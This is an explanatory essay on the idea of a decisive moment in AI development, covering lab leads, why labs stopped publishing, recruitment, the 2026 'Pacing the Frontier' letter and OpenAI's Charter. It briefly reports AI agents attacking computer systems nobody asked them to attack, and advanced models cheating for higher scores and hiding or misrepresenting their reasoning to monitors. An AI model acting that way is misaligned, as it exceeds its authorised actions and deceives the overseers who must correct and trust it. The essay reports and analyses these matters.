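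Amodei was prompted partly by a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Supporters of gradual progress had hoped for an event of this kind. Alexander had mentioned the idea that an alarming but survivable accident might persuade everyone to take AI seriously, and that it would help if this happened five years before the real danger rather than five months. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, so the warning came before any catastrophe but, by his estimate, very late.

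Anthropic's first concrete step was small. After training each new frontier model, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer almost too feeble for words. If the dangerous part of the process took six more generations of Claude, as he supposed for the sake of argument, the waits would total 12 weeks.

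### Has anyone pulled away?

Public results to December 2026 show no lab pulling steadily ahead, as the decisive-moment belief implies one will at some point. First place has changed hands repeatedly. In the spring of 2026, Semafor described Google as having fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, moved ahead, and fallen behind again. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. The leader also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, the skill closer to building better AI.

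Followers are not far behind either. Anyone with enough computers can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show how much ability has spread beyond the leading companies. Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in some dangerous skills. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was about half a year behind the proprietary leaders.

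Followers also compete on price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune, at a fraction of the cost. Investors therefore worry that models will become a commodity. That would contradict what Anthropic told investors in 2023, when it predicted that the models of 2025 and 2026 would put leading companies out of competitors' reach.

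Anthropic's forecast looks better if the lead is financial. AIStockWire attributes 89 percent of the contracts it tracks to OpenAI and Anthropic, with Microsoft a distant third at $70.9 billion. The tracker counts contracts at face value, including optional maximums, and omits computers that companies such as Google build for themselves. But if the figures are roughly right, few newcomers could afford to compete on the same scale. OpenAI and Anthropic share that advantage, which could last for ordinary commercial reasons.

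All these comparisons cover only models that companies have released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on Astra while its customers were still using the weaker GPT-5.6. A lab that had moved ahead in private would look level with its rivals until it revealed its lead. The comparisons also measure the size of a lead at one moment, which is little evidence of whether it could become permanent. Most of the record comes from years when people did nearly all the research, whereas the belief is about what happens once AI does it.

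### AI that works on AI

That change has begun. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produced most of the code at the big AI companies, although four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line. Anthropic reported the same month that the length of task a model can reliably finish was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. As an example, the company said that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, could handle tasks that take a person four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take twelve hours, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. By September Amodei thought that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

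Anthropic's figures show that the doubling time has shrunk, which revives the case for a fast takeoff. In the toy model of self-improvement, where ability I grows at a rate proportional to I^k, doubling times shrink when k is greater than 1. But the figures don't prove that k is greater than 1, because companies were also spending far more money, which would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing.

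OpenAI's figures show how much its research still depends on people. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the company's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their old speed, research as a whole would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast. Anthropic made the same general point by citing Amdahl's law, the computing rule behind this calculation.

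These figures all measure speed, and none shows that a lead is becoming permanent. Several companies are speeding up at once, and employees take know-how with them when they leave. Axios reported in August that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start a company that aims to automate AI research, and that Lilian Weng had left the start-up Thinking Machines to lead work on self-improvement at OpenAI.

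Faster progress still makes a lead larger, even if the gap between labs stays the same in days. The gap between the best proprietary models and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days. Assuming, roughly, that both follow the same curve, the leader is about 35 percent ahead with a doubling every seven months and 70 percent ahead with a doubling every four months. If AI research brought the doubling time down to two weeks, the same 93 days would give the leader a hundredfold advantage.

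## Why labs stopped publishing

How long a lab keeps its lead depends partly on what it publishes, because rivals who have its papers can skip much of the work. In 2015 most leading AI developers published freely. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest results at conferences, and OpenAI's founders promised to make their work available to everyone. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping their most powerful models to themselves.

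### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?*, which appeared six days after OpenAI's launch, set out the safety argument against publishing. He imagined a race between two builders. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, and tests for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good.

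Publication removes that advantage. Suppose Dr. Good's team discovers how to build a superintelligence and puts its findings online, but waits to switch one on until it has run tests. Dr. Amoral can download the findings and switch one on without waiting. The pace of AI research then depends on "the most careless person in the world".

The argument assumes a fast takeoff and an AI that is hard to control. Alexander thought OpenAI's plan would make sense if progress were slow and control easy. In a fast takeoff, there would be too little time for sharing to help. Builders would have to test early, on a system about as clever as a cow, and hope that it stayed well behaved when it became superhuman. Publishing would take away the time they needed for those tests.

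Alexander then asked what openness was supposed to prevent. Commercial dominance didn't worry him much, because rivals and governments can end it. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to respond, and that is when publishing is most dangerous. Even a world ruled by Larry Page seemed to him much better than extinction. This step is weaker than the rest, because a small risk of extinction could still be worth taking to avoid a likely and permanent dictatorship, and Alexander gave no probabilities for either.

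In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) questioned whether takeoff would be fast, because the first human-level AI would need so much computing. If he was right, Dr. Amoral could not do much with the plans alone. Hibbard wanted overwhelming public opposition to large, secret AI projects.

### Sutskever's reply

On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published copy emailed Musk to warn him that open-sourcing AI would not by itself solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The sender linked to Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within an hour.

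He didn't dispute the argument. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has an overwhelming amount of hardware. So as OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "open" in the company's name, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed in a reply five minutes later.

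OpenAI therefore had a practical reason to stay open at first and a safety reason to close later. It didn't entirely hide the safety reason. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired*, saying that giving research away was best for now but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The remark about recruitment stayed private until the lawsuit.

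Sutskever mentioned hardware but did not address the problem it raises. If published methods are most useful to whoever has the most computers, then in 2016 OpenAI's papers were most useful to Google, the company OpenAI's founders least wanted to win. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critic made the related complaint that sharing results made it easier to create more competitors to DeepMind, some of them less committed to safety.

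### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom gave the fullest treatment of how open AI development should be in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He separated the control problem, how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. In his view, publishing science and code tends to make the control problem harder and has mixed effects on the political problem. He thanked Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, among others, for their comments.

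Publishing makes AI harder to control because it shrinks the leading lab's lead. In Bostrom's example, a lab needs six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of the AI works. A lab that is nine months ahead can do this and still finish first. If publication has cut its lead to two months, it must either skip at least four months of the work or let a less careful lab overtake it. A lab also needs a big lead to put up with safety measures that make its AI a hundred times slower, even for a while.

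Politically, openness makes it less likely that one small group will take everything, but who gains instead depends on what is scarce. Whoever owns the computers, usually governments and rich companies, has the advantage if everybody has the algorithms. But if computers are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small team might find it.

Bostrom illustrated the second case with a simple model. Each researcher finds each key idea at a rate r per year. After y years, one person has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of n people has found it with probability q = 1 − e^(−nry). If an AI requires k ideas and nobody publishes, the group is (q/p)^k times as likely as the individual to find them all. With ry = 0.1 and a group of ten, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed if the AI requires one idea, and about 13,000 times as likely if it requires five.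 Secrecy therefore strongly favors big labs, while publishing the first four ideas would give small teams a real chance of finding the fifth.

OpenAI's founders had hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this because AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. He also thought competition among AIs would not necessarily protect people, since competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that lived alongside them.

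His best argument for openness is that outsiders must be able to examine a system to correct its builders' mistakes about safety. Builders get plenty of objective feedback on what their system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. He also thought that developers who expect to share in the benefits of a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety.

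Bostrom considered Sutskever's approach of starting open and closing later, without naming him. The approach has some appeal because early papers would probably have spread before the final stage anyway. But if a lab keeps the option of closing, its openness is not a credible promise to share later. OpenAI's early publications could attract researchers, but they gave DeepMind no good reason to worry less about OpenAI.

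His conclusions were tentative. He thought that sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good, and that openness about goals and governance seemed generally good. But sharing science and code close to the arrival of superintelligence seemed, on balance, to increase the risk of extinction.

### A nonprofit goes quiet

MIRI is a useful comparison because it had no product to protect. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning most results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

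MIRI (2018) gave danger as one reason not to publish. A theory of how to control AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance whether it would. The theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, or probability theory, which helped researchers discover modern machine learning.

MIRI thought this danger was smaller if AGI was close, because abstract theory would then have no time to influence the rest of the field. Sutskever had expected secrecy to become more important as AGI approached. Both could be right, since a rival can use a working training method immediately, while new mathematics may take a decade to affect what others build.

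MIRI's other reasons for secrecy were speed and concentration. Its researchers had been shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and seemed to do little good. MIRI admitted that the policy would hurt its collaboration with other safety researchers, but secrecy was still convenient, even for a group with no commercial motive. This makes it hard to infer a lab's motive from its secrecy alone.

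### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

Three months later, OpenAI made its first prominent decision to withhold a model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns during training). With *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a technical paper and a smaller version with 8 percent as many parameters, but kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

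OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and gave partners early access to study them. By August 2019 it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. It released the full model in November. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

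The evidence here favors the safety reason. OpenAI published a paper about the model and gave the model away within nine months, which a company protecting a trade secret wouldn't do. The publicity may have helped OpenAI, which set up a profit-making arm and raised money from Microsoft that year. EFF, the digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman said the model was "probably" safe and that he regretted some of the language, but that the people who made the decision had good intentions.

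However, the safety concern was harm from generated text, not fast takeoff. All the examples of harm in the 2019 announcement involve text, and it doesn't mention the sudden jump to AGI that OpenAI later gave as the reason for its caution. That supports the later complaint by Brundage, who had worked on the release. Belief in a decisive moment may have had an indirect influence, because OpenAI hoped its staged release would be a test case for developers of more powerful models.

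### GPT-4 and competition

By March 2023 OpenAI had a product to protect. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size and design, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications".

The next day, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for not publishing (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He repeated the point in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), saying that OpenAI was in "the competitive phase" and that safety would become the obvious reason only when AI was far more capable, for example able to set up a biological laboratory by itself.

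Without those admissions, it would be hard to tell the motives apart. With GPT-2, OpenAI had described its method but held back the model, which is what a spammer would need. With GPT-4, it sold access to the model but held back the method, which somebody building a rival AI would need. This policy was closer to what Alexander had recommended, but any company would do the same to protect an expensive product. Sutskever's ranking is strong evidence for the commercial reason because he was the founder who had accepted the safety argument in 2016, and he had nothing to gain by playing it down.

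Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI's early openness had been a mistake: "Flat out, we were wrong." But in his 2016 email, he had described sharing as a temporary policy that helped with hiring. Some observers suspected a third motive, the fear of copyright lawsuits over training data. He said that training data was technology like any other, and did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material.

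Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said outsiders couldn't predict where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what it had learned from. For the same reason, he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access.

### DeepMind's embargo

Google had good commercial reasons to regret publishing the transformer in 2017, because OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In the spring of 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before releasing them. Slashdot's *DeepMind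 is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers today.

The evidence again points mainly to competition. In Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A model's poor results don't teach anyone how to build a dangerous AI, so Alexander's argument gives no reason to hide them. The sources are anonymous, but their accounts fit a lab that had become central to Google's products.

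A six-month embargo also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. In six months, capability grows by a factor of about 1.8 if it doubles every seven months, and about 2.8 if it doubles every four. The commercial reward for secrecy grows along with the danger that Alexander described, so it gets harder to tell which of the two motivates a lab.

Competition can also push labs toward openness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted enormous attention with a free model that displayed its step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden in its own models. Altman then said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). The company planned to show more of its models' reasoning but, according to The Decoder, still had to consider that competitors might reverse-engineer it. Altman later told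 Stratechery that hiding a feature left room for somebody else's "viral moment", which is a concern about customers rather than an argument that secrecy protects nobody once a rival has published.

### Models that stay inside

The safety reason is even stronger for the newest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

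The labs feared how the models themselves would behave. Trial-and-error training had taught models to cheat for higher scores, and sources said that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. A company that holds back its best model for this reason gives up sales, which makes the reason more believable than it was in 2023.

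But labs still have a commercial motive. A lab can use an unreleased model to design its successor and sell the results of the model's work. Mills describes one such proposal, in which frontier AI stays inside the top companies and outsiders get access through products for business, science and mathematics. Such a lab would keep the most valuable use of the model for itself. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

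Restricting a model to internal use is also a weak safeguard. Alexander's Dr. Good worked out how to build a superintelligence but wisely didn't build it, whereas these labs have already built the models they fear. Unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a model can do damage outside the company even if it is never released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

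### Guessing in the dark

Secrecy can intensify the race it is supposed to make safer, because labs have to guess what their rivals are hiding. Suppose two labs are level, and each has an internal model three months ahead of its public one. Neither knows how far ahead the other's internal model is, so each cautiously assumes six months. Each then believes it is three months behind and has a reason to cut its testing short.

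Musk reasoned this way in February 2016, when he wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". DeepMind was publishing a lot of research at the time, but this had not reassured him. More openness about capabilities might not help either. Bostrom cites a simple model in which knowing rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous.

The loss of outside checks is easier to establish. In 2016 anyone could read a leading lab's papers and try to reproduce the results. By 2026 most of what the public knew about the danger of unreleased models came from the companies or from employees willing to talk to reporters, which can be risky. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind staff in London were increasingly frustrated by contracts that restrict what they can say publicly about AI. According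 to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts for new employees, but researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

Labs can allow some checking without publishing their methods. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic briefly gave each other access to their models for safety tests. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) called this rare. The arrangement was close to what Bostrom had recommended, since each company could look for problems the other had missed without learning how to copy its models. But each company gave access voluntarily and could withdraw it, and the tests could cover only the models it agreed to share.

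## How the belief helped labs recruit and keep staff

Sutskever defended open publishing in 2016 partly because it helped OpenAI hire. The founders' belief in a decisive moment also attracted recruits. If a few people will settle the future of AI within a short period, working for the right group seems to matter more than almost any other job.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the belief can attract recruits. If a lab's 50 researchers together raise the chance that AI goes well by five percentage points, each one's equal share is a tenth of a point. If eight billion lives depend on the outcome, that share is worth eight million lives. At a lab with 5,000 employees and the same effect, each share is still worth 80,000 lives, far more than a surgeon can save in a career. But if the smaller lab lowers the chance by five points, each researcher's share is eight million lives lost. The belief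 makes the job important whether the lab helps or harms, so a recruit also has to believe that this particular lab is the careful one.

### "Do the right thing" and another $100,000

OpenAI's founders relied on both the mission and money to attract researchers. In November 2015, while they were drafting the launch announcement, Brockman told Musk that it had to appeal above all to researchers. He wanted to present OpenAI as a neutral group that cared about humanity winning, and thought this was also the best way to build a leading research institution. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In his own draft, he admitted that OpenAI's pay was low.

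On December 11, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He wrote that DeepMind was "literally cornering people" at NIPS, a leading AI conference. He thought the recruits were all motivated by the mission, but he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year to show that OpenAI would look after them. About an hour later he reported that the team felt great and was saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

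The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers. Wojciech Zaremba was giving up a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. John Schulman had given up much less, since DeepMind had offered him $250,000 and he thought he could easily get $300,000. The founding team also received shares in Y Combinator, worth about $260,000 at the rate Brockman used to convert bonuses into stock, so they gave up less than the salaries alone suggest.

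By February 2016 Brockman was trying to hire Andrew Tulloch, who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook. OpenAI's standard offer was $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut, so Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm on the offer. Musk answered "Let's go higher" and wrote that without the best people in the world, "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

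Recruits who shared the belief would work for less, but a founder who dreaded a DeepMind victory was willing to pay more. Neither effect was enough to recruit Tulloch. According to Oneindia, he stayed at Facebook, later Meta, until 2023.

The sums on offer were much larger by the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new superintelligence lab. Quartz reported Altman's claim that Meta was approaching OpenAI's staff with signing bonuses and first-year pay rumoured to reach $100 million. Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". In the same message, according to Gizmodo, he said that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its whole research organisation. He had also combined an appeal to the mission with a raise in 2015.

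Andrew Tulloch had worked briefly at OpenAI and co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines when Meta reportedly offered him up to $1.5 billion over six years. That is about 300 times his 2016 pay for each year, though Meta called the figure "ridiculous". He declined, but The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* reports that he later joined Meta, for what Thinking Machines described as personal reasons.

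A company can make offers like these without believing in a decisive moment. If it spends $50 billion on computing, a researcher who makes that computing 1 percent more efficient saves it $500 million.

### Recruits who already believed

Many recruits held the belief before any lab approached them. Many came through AI safety groups and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of the movement, advises people on choosing careers that do the most good.

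80,000 Hours' advice about labs has become more cautious. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) first said that "many" roles there had high potential for reducing risk, but a 2024 rewrite changed this to "some". Between the two versions, OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Altman, and several senior safety staff resigned. The public also learned that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise it or else lose their equity.

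80,000 Hours now describes its advice on working at AI labs as "it's complicated". It favours jobs in safety research, governance and information security, and tells readers to avoid most others, including sales and building stronger models, unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. In February 2024 it still said that even non-safety jobs at the labs could be the best step for some people. Later that year it cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, while a critic argued that it should stop listing OpenAI altogether.

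Applicants sometimes reason that if they refuse a harmful job, somebody else will do it. This applies Altman's 2015 argument about Google to a single job. 80,000 Hours finds the argument weak, because a lab that prefers one candidate probably expects better work from that person, and the high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. It also warns that people who join may come to take the risks less seriously because of the people around them, and may find the pay hard to give up. 80,000 Hours has its own connection to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

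Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey that gives some evidence of how well this recruitment works. The 329 respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and some of them worked at AI labs. They listed, without prompting, the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20 percent named 80,000 Hours, 11 percent named Yudkowsky's writing and 4 percent named Bostrom's. Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants. It did not sample lab staff as a whole, so the results can't show what share of lab staff came this way.

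One career Asya recounts shows how gradual the process can be. A Harvard freshman named Gabe received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and joined a small group that discussed the subject weekly in a dining hall. He went to a workshop and a research bootcamp and became director of Harvard's AI safety group. Eventually several people persuaded him to join OpenAI.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how this community forms its beliefs by analysing its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its recruitment and research reinforce each other. They illustrated this with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and ends up building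 language models at a technology company.

The study describes the community's practices but doesn't measure how many people they persuade. A belief that spreads this way can still be true, but the way it spreads is a reason to be careful about agreement among insiders. If the forecaster who predicts AGI, the adviser who recommends a lab and the researcher who does the hiring all learned from the same forums, their agreement counts for less than three independent opinions.

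### Do rivals copy what candidates praise?

If recruits care about safety, a careful lab should find hiring easier, and its rivals should notice the candidates they lose. Amodei relies on this in claiming that rivals take an interest in a practice once candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is so decentralised. Decentralisation would also make the effect hard for outsiders to detect.

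The best evidence that labs copied one another in some way is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a 2023 set of rules for handling more dangerous models. 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced the similar frameworks that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted within about a year. The two labs may have wanted to attract staff, or equally to satisfy governments or the press. Some candidates do choose labs on safety grounds. The Decoder reports that Altman's push to commercialise quickly led some safety researchers to leave OpenAI for Anthropic.

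Military work was a harder test of employees' influence. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter put more pressure on the companies than messages from a few lost candidates could have. Yet both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, and Google later signed its Pentagon contract.

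Cost may explain the difference. A company can publish a safety framework at little cost, and candidates will notice if it doesn't have one, but refusing a Pentagon contract means losing business to whichever rival accepts it. Amodei's claim is therefore most plausible for practices that cost little, and doubtful for the expensive ones that would matter most in a close race. Anthropic's success in hiring could also make its rivals less careful, if the people it attracts would otherwise have argued for caution inside OpenAI or Google.

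### Leaving, and threatening to leave

Staff who joined because the stakes were high can also object when they think a lab is being reckless. In the spring of 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligence, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power but reportedly hadn't provided it. After they left, OpenAI dissolved the team. By resigning, they warned the public but left fewer people inside the company to press for caution.

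A few months earlier, employees had used their power far more effectively and for the opposite purpose. Their threat to leave helped Altman get his job back after the board fired him in November 2023. Altman had seemed willing to take them to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission would not have bound them. Loyalty or money could explain the threat as well as conviction could. But conviction would not clearly have led employees to side with the board, because anyone who thought OpenAI had to be at the frontier when AGI arrived had a reason to save the company first and argue about its leadership later.

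*What should you do next?*, a more recent guide from 80,000 Hours, tells employees of frontier labs that they have influence that "may disappear soon". It reports that OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. The idea of a short critical period draws people into the labs, and the guide also uses it as a reason to speak up once they are there.

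### "Pacing the Frontier"

The broadest attempt so far came on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies warned that automated AI research might make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

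akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a copy of that day's list. It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2, according to Willison (2026), there were 1,324, and Sutskever was one of them. Zaremba and Schulman had signed too, so the letter had the support of at least three of the researchers OpenAI had worked to keep in 2015. Altman's contrast between missionaries and mercenaries doesn't fit the list well. Shengjia Zhao, one of the researchers Meta had hired away from OpenAI the previous summer, signed as Meta's chief scientist.

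*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an estimate based on LinkedIn employee counts that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's higher share is consistent with worried people choosing to work there. But Amodei had also signed, so Anthropic's employees could sign without fear of annoying their chief executive.

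The letter was hardly a revolt at OpenAI either. Both companies endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories weren't yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

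Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi agreed that the letter was soft but defended the wording, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories.

Many signatories explained in public comments why they wanted to be able to slow the technology they were still building. One at Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the initial training of Anthropic's models, wrote that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and that it would be prudent to have a way to slow down. Another Anthropic employee wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

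Money could explain why they stayed, but so could the belief. A researcher who resigns alone barely delays the lab and gives up any say in what it does at the critical time. If a whole lab stops alone, a less careful one may take its place. Stopping together avoids both problems, and the higher people think the stakes are, the more they should want it. The belief therefore seems to make staff more willing to stop together and less willing to stop alone. The letter is only modest evidence of this, because signing carried little risk once employers had approved. OpenAI's staff threatened to walk out in 2023, whereas the letter's signatories in 2026 petitioned the government without threatening anyone.

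In July, most of the signatories' comments treated a slowdown as an option for later. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote that the tools had to exist "before the decisive moment arrives", but the letter gave no way to recognise that moment. By November, Mills reported, some employees had gone further and wanted to stop training new frontier models.

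## Safety promises that depend on recognising the moment

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted a way to slow down later. Since 2018, labs had been making similar promises to compete now and behave differently once the critical point arrived. Racing most of the way does little harm if only the last stretch matters and the lab stops in time. The promise also requires no sacrifice on the day the lab makes it. The lab can keep it only if somebody recognises that the critical point has arrived and the lab then gives up a prize that looks closer than ever.

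### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its Charter, published in April 2018. It pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, because it feared that the last stage would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

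Brockman's "better red than dead" email from that January had much the same logic. If the leading lab were one month ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the next competitor, OpenAI dropping out would let the leader spend nine months on safety instead of one without being overtaken.

OpenAI left itself wide discretion, however. It said it would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and it named no outside judge, so its own executives and board would have to conclude that a rival was careful, well-meaning and ahead. Yet the founders had started the lab because they distrusted the field's leader. OpenAI also insisted in the same Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

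The trigger is also ambiguous when several labs are competing and none is clearly ahead. Suppose AGI is 90 percent likely within two years and five labs are equally likely to build it first. If "success" means being first, each lab has an 18 percent chance, so none has to stop. If it only means building AGI, all five might pass 50 percent at once, and the Charter has no rule for who should assist whom.

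By 2026 the two-year condition was arguably met. Hassabis thought AGI was "close at hand", and Altman said the world was already in the singularity. Neither gave a probability for AGI as the Charter defines it, systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", but someone who held either view would be unlikely to put the chance by late 2028 well below one half. The other condition, that a rival gets close "before we do", was not clearly met. Anthropic was the obvious candidate, but in October its best model was roughly level with OpenAI's, so OpenAI could truthfully say that nobody was ahead. The clause therefore required nothing of OpenAI in a very close race, when labs have the most reason to skip precautions.

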